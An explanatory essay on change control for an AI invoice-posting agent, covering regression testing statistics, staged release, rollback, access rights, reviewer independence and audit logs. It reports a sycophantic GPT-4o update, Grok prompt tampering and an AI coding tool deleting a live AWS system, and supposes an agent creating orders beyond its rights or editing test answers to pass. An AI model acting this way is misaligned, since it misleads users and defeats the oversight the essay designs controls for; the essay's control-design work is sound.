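When the finance director approved the $5,000 limit in the accounting system, the ticket showed exactly what would change, and three test results showed how the system would treat later invoices.

An approver learns much less from a ticket to replace the agent's model, because it names two models and nobody can read the difference between them. A new prompt is easier to read, but the text doesn't show what the agent will do with it. A passed test is also weaker evidence, because it shows only what the agent did once. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this with "flaky" tests in ordinary software, which pass on one run and fail on the next although nobody has changed the program.

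The approver can rely instead on a regression test with an error limit that the company agreed on beforehand. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running a fixed set of test cases whenever the model, the prompt or the ranking of retrieved documents changes, and after major updates to the documents. Approving the change then means accepting an estimated error rate on a particular mix of invoices, and the approval is about as reliable as that estimate.

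### How many test invoices are enough?

Suppose the company tests a new version on 25 past invoices whose correct treatment it knows, and the agent makes no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n correct results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

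For 25 invoices, p is about 11%, so the agent could be making 1,100 errors a month and still have passed. For 300 invoices, p is about 1%, or 100 errors a month. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same values of p.

A strict limit also rejects good versions. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would get through 300 invoices without an error only 22% of the time. The company can avoid this by testing more invoices and allowing a few errors.

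| Test invoices | Errors allowed | Highest error rate compatible with a pass | Chance that an agent with a 0.5% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 11.3% | 88% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% | 61% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 22% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 56% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 1.0% | 79% |

Running 2,000 invoices through the agent at 5 cents each costs $100. Finding the right answers costs far more, since a clerk who needs five minutes for each invoice would take about 167 hours. The company can reuse those answers to test later versions, and it may already have thousands of invoices that clerks matched before it deployed the agent, though clerks make mistakes too.

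Some tests work without a known right answer. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* points to methods that check whether results relate to one another as they should. For example, if the agent refers an invoice to a clerk because the price is too high, it should also refer the invoice when the price is higher. Changing the date's format should not change how the agent treats the invoice.

The figures in the table assume that the test invoices are a random sample of those the agent will receive. Running 30 invoices ten times each gives 300 results but little evidence about other invoices. The company also has to keep some test cases from whoever writes the prompt, because a developer who adjusts the prompt until all 300 invoices come out right has shown only that it works on those 300.

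### Comparing the old version with the new one

An approver usually also wants to know whether the new version is worse than the current one. If the current error rate is 2%, a rise to 4% would add 200 errors a month. The number of invoices needed to detect a change from p₁ to p₂ is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With rates of 2% and 4%, the formula gives about 1,140 invoices per version.

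The company can often manage with fewer if it runs both versions on the same invoices. The invoices that both versions get right, or both get wrong, then tell it nothing about which is better. If b is the share that only the old version gets wrong, and c the share that only the new version gets wrong, the number becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (c − b)²] / (c − b)²

Suppose both versions get the same 1.5% of invoices wrong, and the new version corrects another 0.5% that the old one got wrong but makes errors on 2.5% that the old one got right. The error rates are still 2% and 4%, but the company needs only about 580 invoices. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, the second formula would give 1,140 again, so pairing reduces the sample needed only to the extent that both versions tend to get the same invoices wrong.

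Random variation in the agent's answers reduces that benefit, but running each invoice several times and averaging the results counters this. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), going from one answer per question to ten reduced the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2% to 7.5%. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that variation between answers to the same question typically adds more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging cut the smallest difference a paired comparison could detect from 4% to between 1% and 2%.

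Published scores are a poor substitute for such a test. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared the ten leading models on a benchmark with 12,032 questions and found that the benchmark could not reliably separate four of the nine pairs of adjacent models in the ranking. A half-point improvement reported by a vendor may therefore be noise, and the benchmark probably contained no invoices.

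*AgentAssay* (2026) defines a regression in an agent as a statistically significant drop in quality. The definition is reasonable, but it would be a bad rule for approving changes, because small tests rarely find significant differences and so can let a worse version through. If the old version makes six errors in 300 invoices and the new one makes twelve in another 300, the difference is not significant, although the error rate may well have doubled. The company should instead require evidence that the new version is not worse by more than an agreed margin, such as half a percentage point. A test with too few invoices would then not be enough to approve the change.

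### Why a better average can hide new errors

An update that lowers the overall error rate may still raise it for some invoices. Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026) counted negative flips for several small open-weight models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the score on a set of school maths problems rose by 3.1 percentage points, but Qwen3 got 31 of 1,196 problems wrong that Qwen2.5 had solved.

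Each model answered each problem only once, so some of those flips may come from answers that vary between runs. Xu and Wu avoided this problem by using 50 answers to each question. They counted a question as worse only if the share of right answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. When they shuffled the models' labels at random, the procedure found practically no changes, so the changes it found with the correct labels are unlikely to be chance. They compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on three benchmarks. In all six comparisons where the average score rose, results got reliably worse on at least 4.4% of the questions. Asking each question once would not have been enough to confirm any of the improvements or declines.

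The invoice company will probably see lower rates than these, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks that the models sometimes failed, whereas most invoices are easy and will probably stay easy. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) found a similar mix of gains and losses in two small open-weight models, but for one of them, chance alone could have produced that many losses.

A minor update is not necessarily safer. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips (cases the old model got right and the new one got wrong) when the new model was only slightly better. The models in that study are now very old, but an approver should still be wary of skipping the test just because the vendor calls an update small.

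New errors can also do more harm than the same number of old ones. The company may know that its agent misreads invoices in foreign currencies and have a clerk check them. If a new model corrects 150 of those errors a month but makes 100 new ones on freight charges, the agent makes fewer errors overall, but the clerk's checks aren't designed to catch the new ones.

The approver therefore needs results for each kind of invoice, as in the weekly test. *CASPER* (2026) takes up an argument by Ma and colleagues that regression tests should judge groups of similar cases, because results on single cases vary too much and the overall average is too coarse. But the groups have to be large enough. About 2% of the company's invoices have an unlisted freight charge, so a random sample of 300 would contain about six. Finding no errors in those six would still be compatible with an error rate of 39%. The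 company would do better to test 300 invoices with unlisted freight charges and report those results separately from the random sample.

Looking at why a case failed also helps. On a benchmark of precise instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 percentage points below GPT-5.5, but the gap almost disappeared when Xu and Wu ignored small differences in formatting. If the invoice company's harness accepts only "4471" and the new model returns "PO 4471", the invoice fails, as it would if the model had picked the wrong order. But a developer can correct the format in an afternoon, and might not be able to stop the model from tending to pick the wrong order.

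Correcting it may mean changing the prompt as well as the model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), from a company that has to replace the models in its products roughly every 12 months, notes that a prompt written for the old model can put a new one at a disadvantage. The ticket should therefore list the model and prompt for approval together, and the final test has to use both.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

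OpenAI had far more test data than the invoice company, but in April 2025 it still approved a bad update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic and flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to approve the update.

The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

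Before release, the combined model generally did well in automated evaluations, including those of behaviour. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had no figures on it to weigh against the favourable results. It released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

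The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving and changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday, OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

More users in the A/B test would probably not have helped. According to OpenAI's first explanation, which a forum user copied into *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. People tend to like flattery at first, so testing whether they liked the model favoured sycophancy. The invoice company could make the same mistake if it judged new versions by how few invoices they refer to clerks, because a version that posted every invoice would get the best score.

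OpenAI changed its approval process afterwards. It said it would treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned to try some updates on volunteers first, and promised to announce even subtle updates. The rule about testers' judgement is probably the most useful part for an accounting department. If the new version's results look odd to a clerk, the department could record the objection in the ticket and require the approver to answer it in writing before the release.

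### Do more approvals make changes safer?

After a failure like this, many organisations add another approver. In ordinary software, this is often a change advisory board, a committee outside the development team that reviews proposed changes. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group owned by Google, studied these boards by surveying people who build and run software.

DORA's *Accelerate* (2019) found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Respondents whose organisations required an external board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA's explanation is that extra approvals slow releases, so teams release changes in large batches, which fail more often.

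The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against approval boards than it looks. DORA's measure of performance includes how often a team releases software and how long a change takes, so a board that delays changes will lower the score almost by definition. The finding about failures is more relevant, but it relies on what respondents reported. Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering data, suspects that many answers to DORA's earlier surveys were guesses, because most people he has asked for such data don't have any.

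Forrester's *The New Change Management* objects that DORA compared central approval with local approval but did not test whether companies need a change process at all. Forrester's own research found that effective change management was associated with better system availability. But it agrees with DORA about approval boards, as it found no link between sending every change to a board and a lower failure rate.

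*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a report by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, analysed more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. About 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of those that firms classed as major. Change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected no changes that year.

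A board that approves nearly every change may still be useful, since staff may prepare a change more carefully when they know a board will see it. Major changes are harder, and might have failed even more often without a review. The FCA also found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had fewer incidents, which is some evidence in favour of an established process. None of these studies was an experiment, so better-run firms may differ in several ways at once.

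The evidence is against relying on a distant committee to notice a faulty change, and the case seems stronger for a new model than for ordinary software. A board member with the right experience might find a mistake in program code, but can't detect a model's faults from its name. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends automated tests and review by a colleague, which still prevents authors from approving their own changes. It leaves boards to coordinate teams and weigh speed against business risk.

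The finance director could decide in advance what error rate is acceptable for the invoice agent and whether the company can risk a new model in December. The director doesn't need to judge the model, because one of the developer's colleagues can check that the test used the right invoices and that the error rate is within the limit. Medical device regulators already agree to some changes in advance on similar terms.

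### Staged release

The FCA found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had fewer failures. The invoice company can't split an update to a hosted model into smaller changes, since the vendor replaces the whole model at once, but it can use a staged release, limiting how many invoices the new model handles at first.

The company might begin by letting the new version process a random 10% of invoices for a week, or about 230, while a clerk checks each result, which would take about 19 hours. If the new version has a 4% error rate, it will make about nine errors that week, compared with 93 if it processed every invoice. If the clerk finds no errors, an error rate above 1.3% is unlikely. The company could then move to half of the invoices for another week, and then to all of them. Choosing invoices at random matters because a developer who starts with the easy suppliers will learn little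 about the difficult ones.

The company should also decide beforehand when to go back to the previous version. If it does so after three errors in the first week, it will almost certainly catch a version with a 4% error rate. It will also stop a version with a 0.5% rate about one time in nine, which seems acceptable.

A staged release reveals only the faults that somebody looks for. Anthropic's serving faults of 2025 and OpenAI's sycophantic update both reached small groups first. The invoice company can detect faults more easily than either vendor, because an accountant can usually tell whether an invoice should have been posted, whereas a thumbs-up doesn't show that an answer was good.

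### Going back after the old model has gone

Rollback means restoring the previous version. The company puts back the old prompt text or the old model name in the settings, but this doesn't correct the accounts. If the new version ran for three days before anyone noticed a fault, it processed about 1,000 invoices, and clerks have to find and reverse the wrong entries.

Going back to an old model also works only while the vendor still runs it. If the company switches from Claude Opus 4.5 on 10 December, it has 43 days to switch back, because the model retires on 22 January. If it instead starts a staged release on 4 January, with a week at 10% and a week at half, the new model takes over fully on 18 January, and the company has only four days left to switch back. If a credit note reveals a fault on 25 January, the company can no longer return to the old model.

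Many developers give themselves no such period. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, collected changes in public GitHub projects that replaced a retired model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and estimated that 82% of them came after the shutdown date. Developers of popular projects did not switch earlier than others. Developers who switched after the shutdown had no old version to return to or to run beside the new one. Only 4.5% of their descriptions of the changes mentioned an evaluation or a regression test.

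Longer notice seems to help. About 89% of the replacements for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, came after the shutdown, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. Replacing that service meant rewriting code instead of just changing a model name, which may also have made people plan ahead. Kim notes that a late change doesn't always mean something had broken, and some of these projects were no longer in active use. A listed company should do better than a typical GitHub project, but Anthropic would give it the same 60 days.

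In about 8% of the genuine replacements, the failure was hard to notice because the program caught the error and returned something else, such as an empty result. One program for identifying dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. If the invoice agent's harness treated a failed request as "no discrepancy found", it would post every invoice after the shutdown, so the company should test what happens when the model doesn't respond.

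Sheng and Lu sent the 10% of cases that seemed most likely to be negative flips back to the old model. With the warning signals they were testing, accuracy clearly improved in only one of three trials, because the old model got some cases wrong that the new one had right. The invoice company could send such cases to a clerk instead, which would still be possible once the old model was no longer available.

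Before the shutdown, the company should run the old model on every test invoice several times and save the results for later comparisons. It also needs a fallback, which could be a second model from another vendor if the company has already tested it with its own prompt and approved it. Rerunning 300 invoices on it each month would cost about $15. If neither model is good enough, the company could lower the limit in the posting tool from $5,000 to $500 while it corrects the prompt, so clerks see the larger invoices.

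## Who may change an agent, and what may the agent change?

A regression test protects the invoice company only if nobody can change the agent without running the test. In older accounting software, the approval limit was a field that only a handful of IT staff had permission to edit, and the company could list them by name. An agent takes its instructions from ordinary text, so many more people can change its behaviour, including some who don't know they can, and the agent may be able to change it too.

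### Five jobs for each change

When the company raised the limit in its accounting system, a different person did each of five jobs: requesting the change, writing it, testing it, approving it and releasing it. The table shows who might do those jobs for the agent if the company adds no new rules.

| What changes | Requests | Writes | Tests | Approves | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Head of accounts payable | Developer | Clerk | Finance director | Production support |
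| Limit in the posting tool | Head of accounts payable | Developer | Clerk | Finance director and IT owner | Production support |
| Tools | Developer | Developer or outside vendor | Second developer | IT owner | Production support |
| Retrieval corpus | Anyone in purchasing, legal or finance | The same person | Nobody | Perhaps a manager, for business reasons | The same person, by saving a file |

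The last row is the problem. Suppose 40 employees can save files to the shared folder that the agent searches. A buyer in purchasing saves a memo allowing one supplier to charge up to 10% above the order price until the end of the year. The agent finds the memo and starts posting that supplier's invoices. Under the old fixed rule, the buyer would have needed someone to change the 2% tolerance in a restricted table. The memo may be honest, but a buyer who takes bribes from the supplier could write the same one. Because the buyer has no login to the accounting system, a review of who can access it would not find the risk.

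Business staff may have other ways to change the agent without touching code. If the harness has a settings page with the system prompt in a text box, anyone who can open the page can rewrite the prompt. A clerk who corrects the agent in a chat window may cause it to save a memory that affects later invoices. Someone with administrator rights may be able to connect another tool with one click. The table's first three rows describe what the company intends, but the permissions on the page or folder determine what people can actually change.

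The company should therefore include these permissions in its regular review of access rights. It can also separate writing documents from approving them. *ContextNest* (2026), a design for managing the documents that agents read, has a mode in which nobody can publish a version they wrote, even if they may approve other people's. The software that changes a document's status enforces the rule, so a user can't avoid it by bypassing the approval screen. With 30 contracts a month, a second person would spend a few minutes on each. Like any segregation of duties, this wouldn't stop two people from colluding.

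### Two changes to Grok's prompt

In 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice blamed unauthorised changes to the system prompt for the behaviour of its chatbot, Grok. In February, a line added to the prompt told Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone at the company to confirm it. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

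In the early hours of 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had altered the prompt to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had explained the February incident in the same way.

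By xAI's account, the employee in February didn't ask for a review. In May, the company had a review process for prompt changes, but somebody "circumvented" it, according to the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Both times, one person could apparently add text to the live prompt alone, and a review that staff can skip doesn't reliably control changes.

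xAI promised further checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. It also began to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, so that the public could comment on each change, as IT-Online reported.

The first promise describes a very old control that would probably have prevented both incidents. The company lets only a release program change the live prompt, and the program releases only text that a second person has approved. Whoever administers the program could still misuse it, so companies usually reserve administrator access for emergencies and have another person review each use the next day.

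Publishing the prompt is a weaker protection. Outsiders see a bad line only after its release, and only if the published copy matches the live one. Publishing would also be a poor idea for the invoice company, because suppliers could learn how to word an invoice so that it posts. The company could instead have a program compare the live prompt with the approved text every hour and raise an alarm if they differ.

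The invoice company needs such an alarm more than xAI did. Grok's users noticed both changes because they read its answers, but nobody reads the invoices the agent posts. An instruction to accept any freight charge could stay in the prompt until the auditor asked for its change ticket.

### An account for the agent

The agent also needs its own account. If it used a clerk's login, the accounting system would record the clerk as having posted the agent's invoices, and the agent would have all of the clerk's access rights. The agent would also stop working if the clerk left and IT closed the account.

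*Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) argues that any agent able to use up a limit or move an asset needs a lasting identifier, a registered purpose, a lifecycle status and a separate identity for each running instance. If a company runs three copies of an agent at year-end and one of them has loaded an old prompt, separate identities allow the company to disable that copy and leave the other two working. A lifecycle status allows the company to close an agent's account when it retires the agent, as it already does when people leave.

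The principle of least privilege is that an account should have only the rights its work requires. The invoice agent requires few:

| Right in the accounting system | Does the agent need it? | Risk if it has it |
|---|---|---|
| Read purchase orders | Yes | It could reveal prices |
| Post an invoice under $5,000 | Yes | It could post a wrong one |
| Create or amend a purchase order | No | It could create the order that an invoice lacks |
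| Add a supplier or change bank details | No | A false invoice could send money to a stranger |
| Release a payment | No | Nobody could stop a wrong invoice before the money left |
| Change the posting limit | No | It could remove its own restriction |

The third row matters because the posting tool rejects any invoice without an open purchase order, and that check depends on restricting who can create orders. An agent with permission to create orders might try to help by creating the missing one and posting the invoice against it, and every check would pass. Accounts payable departments have long assigned these two jobs to different people, and the same separation works for an agent.

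Rights become harder to manage when the agent acts for a person. Suppose a clerk who may view invoices but not post them asks the agent about one and then types "post it". If the agent uses its own right to post invoices, the clerk gets around the restriction. A safer rule is to allow only what both the clerk and the agent may do, and to record both names. WorkOS, which sells identity software, says such software can already do this for one step of delegation. When one agent starts a second that calls a third, it is less clear whose rights should apply, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats this as an open question.

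NIST's work on the subject is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. Its premise, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, is that companies should treat agents as identifiable entities instead of as automation that runs under shared credentials. The proposal covers agents inside an organisation but not those that arrive from outside, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The invoice company therefore shouldn't expect it to cover a supplier's agent that submits invoices and argues about them.

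NIST took comments until 2 April and received more than 600 formal responses. The description of a 10 November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), still called the demonstration project "planned". NIST has also started a series of blog posts. In the first, in August, it wrote that many of the problems with agents have troubled identity management for decades. The second, on 27 October, covered design tenets. NIST has not finished a guide on agents for the company to follow, but the company doesn't need one to remove rights that the agent never uses.

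### The outage at Amazon Web Services

An outage at Amazon shows what can happen when an AI tool has too many permissions. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, was interrupted in one region. The Financial Times reported in 2026 that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes by itself. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper as reporting that Kiro chose to delete the system and rebuild it. Amazon's AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as an operator, and no second person had to review what they did. The newspaper also described a second outage.

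Amazon rejected much of this. It called the event "user error" and blamed a misconfigured role that granted broader permissions than it should have. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also said that the interruption was extremely limited, that no customer had inquired about it, and that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was entirely false. An AWS spokesperson told PYMNTS, in *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless users configure it otherwise.

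The two versions of events differ on whether the AI was to blame, but not on the access involved. An auditor would probably record the same deficiency either way, that an account could make a destructive change to a live system without a second person's approval. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which fits that reading.

Amazon's defence is partly fair. A tired engineer with the same role could have deleted the same system, and the company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. But an agent is more likely than a person to use excess rights. Such rights often do no harm for years because the people who hold them never think of using them, and a clerk who can create purchase orders may not even know it. An agent receives a list of its tools with every task and looks for one that will finish the job.

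### When agents write the changes

Kiro was changing a system, which is now an ordinary job for an agent. The invoice company's developer may well use a coding agent to write the harness, rewrite the prompt or fix a fault in the posting tool. The five jobs then have to be reconsidered. If the developer requests a change and approves the code the agent writes, the ticket may show an author and a reviewer although only one person saw the code. The simplest rule is to treat the person who requested the change as its author, even if an agent wrote the code, and require a different person to approve it.

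The coding agent should also have no credentials for releasing software and no permission to edit the test invoices or their expected answers. An agent that can edit both the prompt and the tests could make a failing test pass by changing the expected answer. It might do this without intending to deceive anyone, because it believes the old answer is a mistake.

Some agents can also change more of themselves than the notes in their memory. If the invoice agent's account can write to the file that holds its prompt, the agent could rewrite its own instructions. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes storing the rules that govern agents where no agent has write access, and having two people sign every change. A hijacked agent then can't alter the rules that restrict it.

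*L3M* (2026), a system for agents that extend their own abilities, applies a similar principle to authority. An agent can grant rights to agents it has started but never to itself, and only a human can approve certain kinds of program for use. In one pattern, whoever writes a program can't run it, and the approval covers only the program's exact bytes, so changing a single character voids it. The invoice company could use the same method for its prompt by having the approver sign the text itself instead of a ticket that describes it.

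Human reviewers are slow, so a company might have a second agent approve the first one's requests. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a financial services example from Microsoft's guidance on adopting cloud services, in which one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. The paper also quotes the objection that agents, unlike people, can in effect approve their own requests by passing them to one another. The company would at least have to make sure that the first agent can't start the second, write its instructions or choose which agent reviews its work.

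### Does a second copy of the model count as a second person?

Besides catching mistakes, segregation of duties makes fraud harder, because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. Two instances of one model give some protection against misuse if they have separate accounts. If the posting tool requires approval from the reviewer's account, a fault in the first instance's harness isn't enough to get an invoice posted. But both instances read the same invoice, so a sentence in it that misleads one may well mislead the other. Anyone who can edit both prompts also controls both instances.

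For mistakes, the protection depends on how often the two are wrong about the same invoice. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models that judge the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each accepts it, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

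The first term is the chance that both are wrong by coincidence, and the second is the extra risk from weaknesses they share. Suppose the agent handles 200 invoices with unlisted freight charges each month and wrongly posts 5% of them, and the company adds a model that reviews each one before it posts.

| Reviewer | ρ | Wrong invoices posted a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 10 |
| Also 5% wrong, with unrelated errors | 0 | 0.5 |
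| Also 5% wrong, with partly shared errors | 0.36 | 3.9 |
| Also 5% wrong, with fewer shared errors | 0.26 | 3.0 |
| 2.5% wrong, with partly shared errors | 0.36 | 2.7 |
| Also 5% wrong, with identical errors | 1 | 10 |

The values 0.36 and 0.26 come from the same paper, in which Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge true and false statements and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 when they came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. Yet the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another way of reading the verdicts, it was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. As in the table, the company may gain more from a more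 accurate reviewer than from one with a different maker.

Models from different companies don't necessarily make different errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. On one set of questions, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. These models are now old, but since this agreement increases with accuracy, there is little reason to expect newer models' errors to differ more.

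Adding reviewers helps less when their judgments are correlated. A group of n reviewers with an average correlation of ρ is equivalent to about n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent reviewers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent reviewers. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent. At that correlation, a hundred reviewers would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

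The formula's other inputs may be a greater problem. In the table, the reviewer misses 5% of wrong invoices, but models reviewing finished code miss far more. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten current models on 2,180 pieces of code each, half of them wrong. The models could write and run tests, and they didn't know who had written the code. Seven accepted 77% to 94.8% of the wrong code. The other three accepted less of the wrong code but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

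Several models also accepted wrong code more often when they had written it themselves. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other models'. Three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own and 37% to 52% of other models'. Four of the ten models showed no clear difference. The test was hard because the models had already submitted all of this code as finished, so the mistakes they could easily detect were gone. But a second instance of the invoice agent would face the same difficulty, since it would see only the invoices that the first had decided to post. If it did as badly as Opus 5.5 did on its own code, it would stop about one of the ten wrong invoices a month.

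Some evidence supports having different models review the same work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. Together, one review by the model that wrote the originals and one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But two reviews by the best outside model did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. The study is small, and because the errors were planted, it doesn't measure how well a model finds its own mistakes.

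A reviewer that can edit may add errors. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that OpenAI's Codex improved its own drafts on a second pass but Claude did not, perhaps because Claude had already checked its work more thoroughly. In some cases, the reviewer broke a correct solution while tidying it. For the invoice agent, a reviewer should be able to reject an entry and send it to a clerk, but not correct it.

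A fixed rule is a better second check where one exists. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) considers an agent that matches invoices much as this one does. In the paper's calculation, an internal audit team that uses a second agent from the same model family reports only 5.9% of the duplicate invoices with altered payee details that the first agent missed. An outside firm using another vendor's model and a fixed matching rule reports 90%. These figures are calculated from assumptions about shared errors and each team's willingness to report, not measured. Still, the reason for the difference is sound, because a program that compares invoice numbers and amounts doesn't share a language model's weaknesses. But such a program can't judge whether a contract allows a surcharge, which is the kind of question the company bought the agent to answer.

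It seems right to treat two instances of a model as two accounts but not as two reviewers. The company could still use the second instance to find extra errors, as long as it doesn't count that review as the independent approval a control requires. A different model is a better choice, but the company would have to measure what it catches by testing it on wrong invoices from its own records.

Few developers seem to separate an agent from its checker. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public agent projects and documents, many of which mentioned reviewers, critics or judges. Only four clearly showed that the checker was independent. The paper adds that a human reviewer may also lack independence if they see only a summary written by the agent. For example, a clerk who is told that an invoice "matches order 4471, freight as agreed" has to open the invoice and the order to check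 that claim.

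## What can an agent's logs prove?

An auditor who asks about an invoice months after the agent posted it has to rely on what the company recorded at the time.

Suppose that on 18 November 2026 the agent posts an invoice for $3,960 against purchase order 4471, which is for $3,900. The extra $60 is freight. In February the auditor picks this invoice and asks whether the company had approved the version of the agent that posted it, what the agent did, and why it accepted the freight. With a good log, the auditor can establish almost completely whether the version was approved, and fairly well what the agent did. The log is much weaker evidence of why the agent accepted the freight.

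### A record for one posted invoice

COSO's 2026 guidance has its own list of items to record. For the freight invoice, the following would probably be enough:

| Item | What the company stores | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The invoice exactly as the agent received it | $3,960, including $60 freight |
| Model | The name requested, and any name the vendor returned | `claude-opus-4-5-20251101` |
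| System prompt | Version number and hash | Version 14 |
| Settings | Every value the harness sent, plus the harness and API versions | Reasoning effort, temperature |
| Documents | The passages and memory notes the agent read, in order, and a hash of each source | Clause 7 of the supplier's contract |
| Tool calls | The tool's definition, the request and the reply | Order 4471, $3,900 |
| Output | Each reply in full | Request to post $3,960 |
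| Approvals | The ticket for each version, and any clerk who handled the invoice | Tickets for the prompt, model and tools; no clerk |
| Times | When each request and reply passed, all from one clock | 10:42:07 to 10:42:31 |

The harness should write this record, because the model may describe its own actions wrongly. The record also has to contain what the agent read, not just where it looked, because the source may change later. For example, if a buyer amends order 4471 to $3,960 in December, anyone who opens the order in February will see no discrepancy. The same problem arises if the supplier renegotiates a contract after the invoice was posted.

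Some vendor features make a complete record harder to assemble. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, since 2 November 2026 customers have been able to test a feature that keeps a conversation on Anthropic's servers, so that each later request contains only the new messages. The server deletes the conversation within an hour of its last use. With this feature, a single log entry no longer holds everything the model read, so the customer has to keep all the entries and be able to join them.

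Vendors also supply logs. In October, Anthropic began testing an export of request traces to customers' monitoring systems. A customer should still keep its own copy, because a vendor can change what its logs contain. On 24 September, Anthropic stopped returning file names and document titles in the activity feed that business customers use for compliance, even for activities recorded before that date. Customers can look up a missing name with a separate key, but an auditor following a procedure written before the change would have found those fields empty.

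### Tying the record to the approved version

A hash can identify the exact version of the system prompt, because changing "$5,000" to "$50,000" would produce a different hash. When the finance director approves version 14 of the prompt, the ticket stores the prompt's hash. For each invoice, the harness hashes the prompt it loaded and writes the result into the record.

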